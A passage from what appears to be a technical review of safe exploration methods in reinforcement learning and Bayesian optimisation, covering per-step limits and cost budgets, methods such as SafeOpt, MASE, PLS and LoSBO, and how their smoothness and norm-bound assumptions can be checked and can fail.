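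### When the robot also has to draw the map

A robot entering a damaged building may have no map. The second algorithm of Stephens and colleagues builds one using a lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surfaces. The algorithm traces imaginary rays from the robot's position and places possible stopping points along those that cross free space. It links these points into a graph, which grows as the robot moves. This version assumes that every move succeeds, because estimating slip probabilities from lidar data would be a separate problem.

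The robot now looks for places with a view of unmapped space, so the score uses the expected view instead of the GP's variance. This creates a problem that does not arise when the aim is to map the hazard. Suppose the best view is round the corner at the end of a long corridor. The robot cannot yet be sure the far end is safe, and it has no reason to visit the nearer points because they offer no new view. The algorithm therefore also accepts nearby points that bring the explored region closer to a promising view. Radiation readings at these points help show whether the robot can go further.

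Stephens and colleagues compared the algorithm with simpler rules in simulations of the same two sites, with three radiation layouts per site and 30 runs per layout. A robot that used only the GP's best guess μ often entered unsafe areas, as expected, because a place whose best guess is exactly at the limit has an even chance of being unsafe. A robot that turned back at 30% of the radiation limit was safe on almost every run but often explored less. One that turned back at 80% explored more but exceeded the limit far more often. The new algorithm balanced safety and exploration better, though it still exceeded the limit in some layouts, probably because the GP described the radiation poorly.

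They also tested the algorithm on a four-legged Spot robot in a real mine, with simulated radiation. In three runs, the robot mapped between 322 and 348 of roughly 400 accessible square metres without exceeding the limit. These runs show that the method is fast enough to plan on a working robot, but three runs with one radiation layout give little evidence about how often it would fail.

### How prediction errors grow

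So far, we have assumed that the possible outcomes of each of the robot's moves are known. A learned model of the robot's dynamics predicts them only approximately. Let s_t be the robot's true state at step t and F its true dynamics, so that action a_t leads to s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t). The robot plans with a learned model F̂, which predicts the state ŝ_t at step t. The prediction error e_t is the distance between s_t and ŝ_t.

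The error at the next step has two parts. The model may be wrong about the predicted state by up to some amount w. The existing error e_t also passes through the true dynamics, which may magnify it. If F is Lipschitz continuous in the state with constant L_F, then

e_{t+1} ≤ L_F · e_t + w.

Starting from a known state, where e₀ = 0, the bound after n steps is

e_n ≤ w · (L_Fⁿ − 1) / (L_F − 1), or n · w if L_F = 1.

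With w = 0.01 m, this gives the following limits.

| L_F | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 m | 0.049 m |
| 1.0 | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| 1.2 | 0.26 m | 1.87 m |

For L_F = 1.2, doubling the length of the plan makes the error bound about seven times as large. If better data let the agent halve w, it can plan only about four steps further before reaching the same error.

The Lipschitz constant L of the safety value turns the position error into a safety error. The true safety value is at least g(ŝ_t) − L · e_t, so a planned state is safe if

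l(ŝ_t) − L · e_t ≥ h,

where l is the lower bound on g. This is SafeOpt's certification rule with the prediction error in place of the distance between two settings. Suppose the slope changes by at most 2° per metre, the limit is 25° and L_F = 1.2. The slope at the predicted position must then be at most 24.5° at step 10 and 21.3° at step 20. At step 30, the error bound is 11.8 m, and only ground with a slope of about 1.4° or less would pass.

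These are worst-case figures. Real errors may partly cancel, and the dynamics may magnify errors in only a few places. But an agent that needs a guarantee has to plan for the bound unless it can find a tighter one.

Feedback can provide a tighter bound. The calculation above assumes that the agent carries out a fixed list of actions without measuring its state. If it measures its state at each step and steers back towards the planned path, the relevant constant is that of the machine and its controller together. When the controller reduces each deviation to at most 80% of its previous size, L_F is effectively 0.8 and the error never exceeds 0.05 m. The machine then stays within a narrow tube around its plan, and the agent only has to check that the whole tube is safe. The controller must work on the real machine and have some spare steering or braking power for corrections.

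### Plans with a safe ending

*Model predictive control* limits errors in another way. The agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures the new state and plans again. Each measurement resets the prediction error, so errors accumulate only over the steps in the current plan.

Replanning alone does not make the agent safe, however. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it plans only one second ahead, a plan may cover 10 m of certified road and look safe at every point, even though the car can no longer stop before it reaches uncertified road.

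The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a *return set*, a set of states from which the agent has a known way to stay safe. For the car, this could be any certified position where it is stationary. Each plan must include enough certified road to stop, so the car must slow down before it reaches the edge of the certified region. After each step, the agent looks for a new plan that also ends in the return set. If it finds none, it continues with the old plan, which is still safe. This is the same idea as SafeMDP's way back, but for machines with momentum.

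*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* uses this approach for machines with known dynamics and unknown constraints. The agent drives to where a measurement would be useful and always keeps a safe return available. With high probability, it never breaks the constraint, and after a bounded number of measurements it has learned the constraint to a chosen accuracy everywhere it can safely reach and return from. Its efficient version steers exploration towards a goal and replans along the way. The tests used a simulated car. As with SafeOpt, the guarantee requires valid bounds on the unknown constraint. It also requires a correct model of the car, since an error in the predicted stopping distance could invalidate the return plan.

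### Learning the dynamics safely

If the dynamics are also unknown, the agent can fit a GP to them and use w = bσ as the error bound for each predicted step. The certified plan must then keep the entire tube of possible positions within safe states and end with the entire tube inside the return set.

To improve its model, an agent should visit states where σ is large, but a large σ also widens the tube and can make a plan impossible to certify. The agent therefore has to begin with short trips. Suppose L_F = 1.2 and the return set allows an error of up to 0.3 m. With w = 0.05 m, the longest trip the agent can certify has four steps. Once better data have reduced w to 0.01 m, it can certify ten steps and collect data farther away.

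This gives a stopping rule much like SafeOpt's. The agent keeps choosing certified plans that pass through a state and action where σ is above some tolerance, and stops when no such plan exists. If the information capacity grows slowly enough, it stops after finitely many trips. It then knows the dynamics to the chosen tolerance wherever a certified plan can take it. It may never visit some safe states because the tube on the way to them is always too wide.

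The safety guarantee requires a known norm bound on the dynamics, so that w is valid. It also requires valid Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the safety value, and an initial return set with a controller that works there. The Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, L_F, is especially important because the error bound raises it to the power of the number of steps. If the true L_F is 1.3 instead of 1.2, the error after 20 steps can reach 6.3 m, more than three times the 1.87 m in the plan.

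### Certifying whole policies

In some tasks, the agent starts from the same state in every run, as when a robot arm in a laboratory can return to its resting position. The agent then does not have to find its own way back during exploration, and it can certify a whole policy at a time.

The agent considers all dynamics that fit within its error bounds and certifies a policy only if it meets the safety limit under the worst of them. Among the certified policies, it runs the one that passes through the most uncertain states, because it learns most there, and uses the data to narrow the error bounds. More policies then pass the test, and the agent can eventually choose the one with the highest reward.

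If the dynamics have a known RKHS norm bound and the agent starts with at least one safe policy, this approach can guarantee safety during learning and, after finitely many runs, find a policy within ε of the best one the agent can safely reach. The safety limit often applies to the expected total cost of a run, so individual states can exceed a per-step limit even when the guarantee holds.

Finding the worst dynamics for every policy is too slow for a complex machine, so practical versions use approximations. For camera images, they replace the GP with neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, but these networks lack the proven error bound the theorem needs. Such methods have far fewer violations than ordinary learners in benchmark tests, but this is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

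### Starting from a policy that already works

Engineers often have a controller that is safe but slow or inefficient. The agent can explore with a new policy and switch to this controller, the *prior policy*, when the new policy might be unsafe. GoSafe also switches to a safe controller when it interrupts an untested one, but a learned model of the dynamics lets the agent switch before it takes a risky action.

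Suppose the prior policy keeps a rover under control on a sandy slope from any speed up to 1 m/s. The new policy proposes an action, and the model predicts a speed of 0.85 m/s after the next step, with an error of at most 0.1 m/s. The speed will be at most 0.95 m/s, so the rover can take the action and still switch back to the prior policy afterwards. If the prediction were 0.95 m/s, the speed could reach 1.05 m/s, and the rover would have to use the prior policy now.

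This check requires predicting only one step ahead, so prediction errors don't compound. The prior policy handles all later steps. Because the check limits the danger, the agent can also be optimistic about the reward of untested actions. The agent learns from the steps before each switch to the prior policy and can try a better policy next time. But if the prior policy works only in a small region, the agent may switch back so often that it never collects the data it needs to learn a faster policy.

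It is hard to know where the prior policy is safe. If the engineer has tested it only in a simulator, its safe region on the real machine may be smaller. The agent could instead use its learned model to estimate what would happen after a switch, but its errors would again grow as it predicted many steps ahead. A mistake about the safe region can make the check fail even when every one-step prediction is correct. If the prior policy works only up to 0.9 m/s on the real rover, the agent will still accept the action with a predicted speed of 0.85 m/s, and the rover may reach 0.95 m/s, too fast for the prior policy to keep it from sliding.

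## Per-step limits and cumulative cost budgets

Most work on safe reinforcement learning limits the expected total cost of a run, whereas the five central works limit the cost of every step. An agent that must never enter an unsafe state cannot risk entering an unknown one, so it needs a smoothness assumption to learn. With a budget for total cost, the agent can occasionally take that risk and learn without the assumption.

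### Three ways to limit cost

Take a run of N steps, and let V be the number of those steps that the agent spends in unsafe states.

- A *per-step limit* requires c(s) ≤ d at every step, so V must be 0.
- A *chance constraint* requires the probability of any violation, P(V ≥ 1), to be at most p.
- A *cost budget* requires the expected total cost to be at most D. If each step in an unsafe state costs 1 and all other steps cost 0, this means E[V] ≤ D.

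A cost budget limits the average cost over runs. With D = 1, the agent may spend one step in an unsafe state in every run, or 100 steps in unsafe states in one run out of 100 and none in the others.

A small budget implies a chance constraint. Because V is a whole number, P(V ≥ 1) ≤ E[V] ≤ D, so with D = 0.05 at least 95% of runs contain no violation. A budget of 1 or more allows a violation in every run. Problems with chance constraints are hard to solve directly, and the 2024 survey by Wachi and colleagues describes replacing the chance constraint with a budget as a conservative approximation. Every policy that meets the budget also meets the chance constraint, but the budget rules out some policies that the chance constraint would allow.

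Suppose a rover has a 4% chance of slipping into an unsafe hollow and then needs three steps to get out. It meets a chance constraint of 5%, but its expected number of violations is 0.12, which exceeds a budget of 0.05. Counting only the first violation in each run makes the two constraints equivalent, because the expected count then equals the probability of any violation. To do this, the planner only has to record whether a violation has already happened.

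Conversely, if the probability of a violation at each step is at most p, the expected number of violations over N steps satisfies E[V] ≤ pN. A joint guarantee that limits the probability of any violation over 100 steps to δ = 0.05 allows up to five expected violations, a limit reached if one run in 20 spends all its steps in unsafe states. A budget of five expected violations would also allow five violations in every run.

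When costs vary in size, a cumulative budget permits a single dangerous climb. If the cost of each step is the slope in degrees and the budget is 2,500 for 100 steps, a route with 99 squares of 10° and one of 60° has a total cost of 1,050, which is within the budget. A per-step limit of 25° excludes this route and also keeps the total within 2,500.

### Learning within a budget

The comparison of two terrains ruled out exploration without smoothness only under a per-step limit. A budget leaves room for it. Suppose each run has ten steps, each step costs at most 1, and D = 1. The agent knows a policy with an expected cost of 0.6. If it explores unknown states with probability q and otherwise follows the known policy, its expected cost is at most

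0.6(1 − q) + 10q,

which stays within the budget for q up to about 0.043. The agent can explore in one run out of 24, even if every unknown state is unsafe. If the known policy already used the whole budget, the agent could not explore at all.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turned this into an algorithm for MDPs with finitely many states and unknown transitions, rewards and costs. The algorithm estimates the cost of each action in each state separately, from the agent's own visits. The user supplies a policy known to be strictly within the budget, and its expected cost D₀.

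The agent follows this policy until it has enough data for a cautious cost estimate to confirm that the policy is well within the budget. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose cautious cost estimate is at most D. The optimistic reward estimates lead the agent to little-known states, but only as often as the cautious cost estimates allow.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy in every run has an expected cost of at most D. Liu and colleagues call this zero constraint violation, but the agent may still enter unsafe states. If D = 0.1 and each unsafe step costs 1, then 1,000 runs can contain about 100 unsafe steps without breaking the guarantee.

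The paper also bounds the reward that the agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy within the budget. Over K runs with S states and A actions, this loss is at most of the order of

N³ √(S³AK) / (D − D₀),

ignoring logarithms. With ten times as many states, the agent needs 1,000 times as many runs before the bound gives the same average loss per run. The bound also grows as the known policy's cost approaches the budget, because the agent then has less room to explore.

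*DOPE* (Bura et al., 2021) requires the same prior knowledge and also keeps every run's expected cost within the budget with high probability. Its algorithm adds a bonus for little-known actions and chooses optimistically among the transition models that fit the data. The bound on lost reward grows with S√(AK), so ten times as many states require only 100 times as many runs to keep the same bound on average loss per run.

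Liu and colleagues' second algorithm is for users who know that a strictly safe policy exists and know its cost, but don't know the policy itself. Some runs may exceed the budget, but the total excess stays bounded however long the agent learns. This total is a weak measure because runs below the budget offset runs above it.

The bound on the total excess over the budget grows roughly with S³, where S is the number of states. For 100 states, four actions, ten steps and D − D₀ = 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it allows the agent to exceed the budget by the largest possible amount in about 40 billion runs. The bound proves that the total excess eventually stops growing, but it is too large to help in planning an experiment.

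### Learning from violations

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, keep the per-step limit but do not require a safe seed or a known safe policy. They assume only that some policy, starting from the start state, never enters an unsafe state. The agent does not know this policy, so it cannot avoid all violations. The paper bounds the total violation, defined as the sum of c(s) − d over steps in unsafe states, so safe steps do not offset unsafe ones.

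The algorithm, SUCBVI, treats uncertainty in the opposite way from SafeOpt. It considers a state safe until the lower end of the state's cost interval is above the limit, and it learns which states are unsafe by entering them. It also works backwards from the end of the run, marking a state as dangerous if every action there could lead to a state already marked unsafe or dangerous. Among the actions that avoid all marked states, it picks the one with the highest optimistic reward estimate.

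An agent can rarely identify an unsafe state from a single visit. Suppose the cost of a state exceeds the limit by 0.2, the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the agent learns over 1,000 runs with 100 states and δ = 0.1. With the paper's intervals, SUCBVI is guaranteed to recognise the state as unsafe only after about 2,760 visits. If the state offers a high reward, the agent may keep returning to it until then. This may be acceptable if a violation slightly wears a machine, but not if it tips the rover over.

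Over T steps in total, the size of the violations is at most of the order of

√(ST) + S²AN².

The second term covers actions that lead to a state they have never led to before. This can happen at most S²AN times, and each time may spoil the rest of the run. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps per run, this term is 4 million. The cost lies between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has taken several million steps.

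If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least a margin m, then S/m replaces √(ST), and the total size of the violations no longer grows with T. The number of violations is then at most this total divided by m. Without such a margin, the agent may enter a barely unsafe state any number of times.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general. Any algorithm that loses little reward in every MDP must incur violations of order √(ST) in some MDP. In the hard cases, unsafe states are only slightly over the limit, so the agent needs many visits to tell them from safe ones.

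In simulations, SUCBVI's reward settled at the highest level possible without entering unsafe states. Algorithms with a cost budget settled on policies with a low expected cost, but these policies can still enter unsafe states. A second algorithm first explores without any reward, as SafeMDP does, and then produces a nearly optimal and nearly safe policy for any reward the user chooses. It also commits violations while exploring.

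### What a kernel adds

The table compares these methods with SafeMDP, which relies on smoothness.

| Method | Known in advance | Limit | Violations, with high probability | Effect of the number of states S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first algorithm | a safe policy and its cost | expected total cost | none | lost reward grows with S^1.5 |
| *DOPE* | a safe policy and its cost | expected total cost | none | lost reward grows with S |
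| Liu and colleagues, second algorithm | the cost of some safe policy | expected total cost | bounded total excess | excess grows with S³ |
| Xiong and colleagues | a safe policy exists | every step | total size bounded if there is a margin | size grows with S² |
| SafeMDP | safe seed, moves, norm bound and L | every step | none | readings grow at least in proportion to the reachable states |

The first four methods learn nothing about the cost of a state until the agent visits it. Halving the width of the squares on the rover's map quadruples their number. For the same average loss, the bound of Liu and colleagues then requires 64 times as many runs and the *DOPE* bound 16 times as many, although the terrain has not changed.

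With a kernel, the distance over which a reading provides information does not depend on how many squares the engineer divides the ground into. SafeMDP's worst-case bound includes the number of states, but on smooth ground one reading can certify many squares as safe.

The methods without a kernel still work when the cost jumps between neighbouring states. They also learn transition probabilities, whereas SafeMDP requires transitions to be deterministic and known in advance. They suit problems with few states, many repeated runs and violations that do limited harm.

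### Writing several limits in one form

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning: A Generalized Formulation and Algorithms*, express several kinds of limit as a per-step limit that can change over time:

c(s_t, a_t) ≤ d_t at every step t.

The agent learns the limit d_t only when it reaches step t. A constant d_t gives the ordinary per-step limit. To limit the actual total cost of every run, the user sets d_t to the remaining budget. If the budget is 20 and the agent has spent 18.5, the next step may cost at most 1.5.

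The paper acknowledges that this form does not cover limits on expected total cost. It claims that the form does cover a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states, but that number is also an expected total cost. If a move has a 10% chance of putting the agent in an unsafe state once, a budget of 0.1 allows the move, but a per-step limit that must always hold forbids it. The proof avoids this difference by replacing the cost of a state with its expected value under the policy, which the agent cannot measure when it reaches the state. The 2024 survey, which shares two authors with this paper, does not repeat the claim and groups the limit on visits with the other expected-cost limits.

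The paper's algorithm, MASE, makes three assumptions:

- The best policy stays below the limit by some fixed margin at every step.
- The agent can make an *emergency stop* in any state, which ends the run and returns it to the start.
- The agent has an estimate μ of the cost and an error bound Γ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true cost lies within μ ± Γ for every state and action.

At each step, MASE allows only actions with μ + Γ ≤ d_t. If there are none, the agent makes an emergency stop, and MASE penalises the action that led to it. The penalty is larger when Γ is small, because a small Γ makes it more certain that no safe action was available. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the reward minus these penalties, so the agent learns to avoid situations that require a stop.

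The emergency stop replaces SafeMDP's return condition, so the rover may drive into a valley with no way out, because somebody will carry it back to the start. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that retrieving it is expensive or impossible in remote and dangerous places. The agent still needs the equivalent of a safe seed, at least one action it can certify at the start.

Under the assumptions about the error bound and the stop, the agent respects the limit throughout learning with probability at least 1 − δ. If the error bound also shrinks to half the safety margin everywhere and the penalty is large enough, the best policy for the penalised problem is also best for the original one. One version of MASE assumes that costs and future rewards depend on known features of each state and action. Its bound on lost reward depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

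Another version obtains Γ from a GP and relies on a norm bound. Its theorem uses a width factor based on Chowdhury and Gopalan's result but multiplies σ by the square of that factor. With a norm bound of 1, noise of at most 1, an information capacity of 5 and δ = 0.1, the multiplier is about 157 instead of 12.5. The wider interval is still valid here but would make the agent stop far more often than necessary.

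Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues tested MASE on two simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym, a set of benchmark problems. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the limit on the total cost of each run was 20. Over five repetitions, MASE stayed within the limit in every run, including during training. Two standard methods that limit expected cost repeatedly exceeded the limit. A method designed to limit the total cost of every run also exceeded it repeatedly, but less often. After training, MASE's policy earned less reward than the other methods' policies.

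This result is weaker evidence for the cost model than it appears. Because no step can have a cost above 1, MASE allows every action while at least 1 unit of the budget remains. A rule that ended each run when less than 1 unit remained would also have met the limit every time, without a GP. The comparison therefore mainly shows the value of being able to end a run early.

### Tuning a trained policy within a budget

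Smoothness can also help an agent that has a cost budget. Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), the method in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, uses smoothness to compare versions of a policy rather than states.

PLS first trains a policy on recorded runs, so the agent takes no risks during this training, although collecting the data involved risk. The policy is a neural network that takes two target values as inputs, one for total reward and one for total cost, and imitates recorded behaviour that achieved similar totals. The actual cost may be well above or below the target, and the size of the error differs between tasks, so a user with a budget of 20 cannot rely on setting the cost target to 20.

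PLS therefore treats each pair of targets as a setting, much as SafeOpt treats a pair of controller gains. It starts from one pair known to be safe, usually with low targets. To measure a pair, the agent runs the policy several times and averages the total reward and cost. One GP models the expected reward and another the expected cost. PLS certifies further pairs by applying SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule to the upper bound on the expected cost. Like StageOpt, it finishes expanding the safe set before it searches for high reward. The search has only two dimensions regardless of how many states the robot has, so it needs relatively few measurements.

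The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair the agent tests has an expected total cost within the budget. The theorem uses the narrower intervals for a function drawn from a GP. For example, with 400 candidate pairs and δ = 0.1, the width factor b is about 5.2 at the tenth measurement.

Unlike most papers that make this assumption, this one gives a reason for it. Training on a different random sample of recorded runs would have produced a slightly different policy. The paper proves that, for a large sample, the resulting error in the totals behaves like a draw from a GP, apart from a small bias. The proof requires nearly deterministic moves and enough recorded runs with totals close to the targets. It does not show that the kernel used in practice is the right one, and the safety theorem does not account for the bias.

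A second theorem states that PLS finds a pair of targets whose expected reward is close to that of the best safe pair. The analysis, borrowed from StageOpt, supports this only if PLS can reach the best pair from the initial one through certified pairs. The paper also notes that even the best pair may produce a policy far from the best one. Tuning the targets will not produce good behaviour if the recorded runs contain none for the network to imitate.

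The experiments covered nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost budget of 20 and five repetitions. PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost stayed within the budget on every task. On seven of the nine tasks, it also earned the highest reward among the methods that met the budget.

The most informative comparison is with the same kind of policy using default targets, which are the highest recorded reward and a cost of 20. The table shows results for three of the tasks. Costs are divided by the budget, so a value above 1 means the policy exceeded it.

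| Task | Default targets: reward | Default targets: cost | PLS: reward | PLS: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

On the first two tasks, the default targets led to costs over the budget, and PLS corrected this with a small loss of reward. On the third, the default policy was too cautious, and PLS increased the reward by using more of the budget. But PLS had an advantage because it could test its policies on the task before the final evaluation, while the other methods learned only from the recorded runs.

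These results do not guarantee that a per-step limit is met, because the budget applies only to the average total cost. The paper also warns that a few tested policies may exceed the budget even on average, because the GP may fit the costs poorly.

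## Checking the assumptions and recognising when they fail

Like PLS, every method in this family depends on assumptions that someone has to supply beforehand. For most of them, an error in one direction makes the agent unsafe, while an error in the other only slows it down. Some errors can be detected in the measurements, but others go unnoticed until the agent enters an unsafe state.

### The safe seed

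The seed usually comes from experience, such as with a controller already in use or with flat ground around a landing site. If a seed state is unsafe, the agent may break the limit on its first step, and no later part of the method can prevent this. Leaving safe states out of the seed only slows exploration. A seed with little safety margin also slows exploration, because the agent can then certify few neighbours or none.

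Intersecting the algorithm's intervals can reveal a bad seed. SafeOpt and SafeMDP start every seed state with the interval from h to infinity, which for the rover means a slope of at most 25°. If readings on a seed square then give an interval of 27° to 31°, the intersection is empty.

This check also works outside the seed. Correct intervals for the same square all contain the true value, so if their intersection is empty, at least one of them is wrong. If the assumptions behind a joint guarantee hold, the probability of any empty intersection during the whole run is at most δ. An operator who sees one should stop the agent and look for the faulty assumption.

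### The kernel and its length scale

Engineers usually fit the kernel's length scale to data from a similar system or to the agent's own early readings. A length scale that is too long is dangerous because the GP then assigns too little uncertainty to points far from any reading, while one that is too short makes the agent take more readings than it needs.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested SafeOpt with wrong length scales and a wrong kernel on functions from Matérn kernels, using a proven confidence width and δ = 0.01. When the length scale was four times too long, 12.57% of all runs contained a violation. The paper also reports 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function, or 9.4%. One of these figures must be wrong, because an average cannot exceed the worst case, but both are far above the 1% that δ allows. When the length scale was five times too short, the search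 performed worse. A Gaussian kernel with the right length scale did about as well as the correct Matérn kernel, so the length scale mattered more than the type of kernel.

A cautious user can shorten the length scale, but may then have to raise the norm bound. For a Gaussian kernel in two dimensions, halving the length scale at most doubles the norm of g. Lengthening it can increase the norm by any factor, and g may even no longer belong to the kernel's function space, in which case no norm bound is valid.

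Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* that people who know little about a system often use universal kernels, which can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But a close approximation may have a very large norm, and the paper's safety theorem still requires a known norm bound.

To check the kernel during a run, an engineer can compare each new reading with the GP's prediction. In the earlier rover example, the GP predicted a slope of 11.6° for the next square, with a standard deviation of about 4.6° including noise. A reading of 25° would be 2.9 standard deviations away, and a gap that large should occur about once in 300 readings if the GP is right. Several readings this far off suggest that the length scale is too long or the assumed variance too small, but the GP will not widen its intervals in response.

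### Why safe measurements cannot confirm smoothness

Measurements can disprove a smoothness assumption but not prove it. Suppose the rover reads slopes of 15° and 22° on squares two metres apart, each accurate to within 1°. The true slopes differ by at least 5°, so L is at least 2.5° per metre and an assumed value of 2 is too low. If the readings had been 15° and 16°, L = 2 would have passed this test, but the slope could still change much faster between or beyond the two squares.

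Finite data can also, in general, give only an underestimate of the RKHS norm, as Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*. Among all functions that pass through a set of exact readings, one has the smallest norm, and we can compute that norm. The true function passes through the same readings, so its norm is at least as large. More readings can raise this lower bound, but they never give an upper bound.

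Safe exploration makes this worse because all the readings come from the certified region. As in the comparison of two terrains, these readings cannot rule out a sudden drop just outside that region.

The unmeasured part may also be less smooth than the rest. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by *a* at each step. After 100,000 steps, the distance is about 0.00005 times its starting value if *a* = 0.9999, and about 22,000 times its starting value if *a* = 1.0001. An engineer who estimated smoothness only from stable controllers would miss this jump.

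### What happens when the norm bound is wrong

A norm bound that is too low makes the intervals too narrow, and one that is too high can stop exploration. Fiedler and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody can currently derive a reliable bound from realistic knowledge of a non-trivial system. Mathematicians can express the norm in many ways, for instance as a sum over the function's frequencies that gives high frequencies more weight. But none of these turns a fact an engineer might know, such as a maximum rate of change, into an upper bound on the norm. Users therefore cannot even judge which value would be cautious.

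Most implementations simply fix the width factor b at a constant, such as 2, 3 or 4. Finding a suitable constant by trial and error would require the dangerous experiments that the method is meant to avoid.

Fiedler and colleagues first checked how often intervals with b = 2 fail to contain the true function. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 readings from each. On average, 27% of the data sets gave intervals that missed the function somewhere. This failure rate varied greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. The readings all came from the interval [0, 1], while the check covered [−2, 2], so many misses may have been far from any data.

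The next experiment shows how such misses affect SafeOpt. Each version searched 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs per function and 20 tests per run. All versions used a Lipschitz constant 10% above the true maximum slope.

| Version | Runs not started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, b = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
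| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

The runs listed as "not started" are presumably those in which the algorithm could not certify any points as safe beyond its initial seed. Final performance is the safety margin at the algorithm's best guess, as a share of the largest margin anywhere.

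With the norm bound of 2.5, the average violation rate was below the permitted 1%, even though the bound was only a quarter of the true norm. But on one function, 13% of runs broke the limit. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function within the bound, and a low average across functions does not protect an engineer whose one machine often breaks the limit.

The correct bound prevented every violation, but almost a third of the runs never started. With twice that bound, more than two-thirds never started. A user who does not know the norm therefore cannot simply choose a very large bound.

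### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) proposes a version of SafeOpt that estimates the norm as it collects data, instead of relying on a guess. Tokmak and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 and added a safety theorem.

In the 2025 method, the algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far to within the noise, and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms and uses the largest remaining one as the bound B. With the paper's settings, it may discard nearly 80. A neural network also estimates the norm from the data, and the algorithm uses this estimate as a minimum for B. The guarantee does not depend on the network.

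Instead of a known norm bound, the guarantee requires that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions be independent draws from the same distribution. If this holds, the whole run is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ), where γ is the allowed probability of underestimating the norm, not the information capacity. With the paper's γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 89%. The theorem gives this bound with 99% confidence, because the random functions drawn may be unrepresentative.

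Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the real system, so the random functions amount to a prior belief about g, set by the user's choices. In the one-dimensional experiments, each random function combines 500 kernel functions with weights between −1 and 1. Before any readings, its norm is typically about 13. With weights between −2 and 2, it would be about 26. The user still has to judge the norm, although readings now help to correct that judgement.

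The estimate was too low for 2 of 200 test functions, well within the allowed 10%. But the researchers built these test functions in much the same way as the random ones and gave them norms of at most 10, so the test largely satisfied the assumption by design.

In a one-dimensional example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt violated the safety limit with an assumed norm of 1 and missed the optimum with an assumed norm of 25. The new method stayed safe and found the optimum. It also improved policies on six simulated robot tasks and tuned a real Furuta pendulum in 30 experiments, without any safety violations. In these tests, it also estimated separate norms for small regions around the tested settings. These local norms can be much smaller than the global norm, so they may account for part of the improvement over SafeOpt.

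Wenzel and colleagues instead assume that the function is somewhat smoother than its kernel requires. The lower limit on the norm then approaches the true norm at a predictable rate as the readings become denser, and their algorithm extrapolates to estimate the true norm. The estimates were very accurate on functions with known norms. They state that the version designed to give upper bounds never fell below the true norm, but in one of their results it gave 4.49873 for a norm of 4.49880.

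This method does not solve the exploration problem, because it needs exact readings throughout the domain, including the parts that an exploring agent must avoid. The two-dimensional tests used up to 6,561 readings. The method suits functions that a computer can evaluate without risk, such as a slow controller that an engineer wants to replace with a fast approximation.

### Relying on a Lipschitz constant alone

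LoSBO, the method that Fiedler and colleagues recommend, avoids the norm by taking the GP out of the safety check. It requires a valid Lipschitz constant L and a number E that the measurement noise never exceeds. After a reading y at x′, it certifies every setting x for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose L is 2° per metre, E is 1° and the rover reads 15°. The true slope there is at most 16°, so all ground within 4.5 m is safe. If L and E are valid and the seed is safe, no test ever breaks the limit. This is certain because the proof involves no probabilities.

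The GP is still used to choose which certified setting to test next. A bad kernel or a small b can waste measurements but can no longer make a test unsafe, so the user can tune both freely during a run. In the experiments, LoSBO with b = 2 had no violations in a million runs and performed slightly better than even the unsafe versions of SafeOpt.

This separation also means that the proof that SafeOpt explores the whole reachable set does not apply to LoSBO, because that proof relies on the GP's bounds to certify new settings. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw none.

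The comparison also favoured LoSBO. The researchers calculated L from the true function, which no user could do, and the noise never exceeded 0.01. They tested wrong kernels and length scales, neither of which can affect LoSBO's safety, but did not test a wrong L, which could make it unsafe. The results show that LoSBO works well with a good L, but leave open whether a good L is easy to find.

### The dispute over L

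The Lipschitz constant L is easiest to justify when it has a physical meaning. An engineer may know how quickly a motor can heat up or how sharply a slope can change, and control engineers have long used such limits. LoSBO's safety proof also works with any known limit on how much g can fall over a given distance, even if that limit doesn't grow in proportion to distance.

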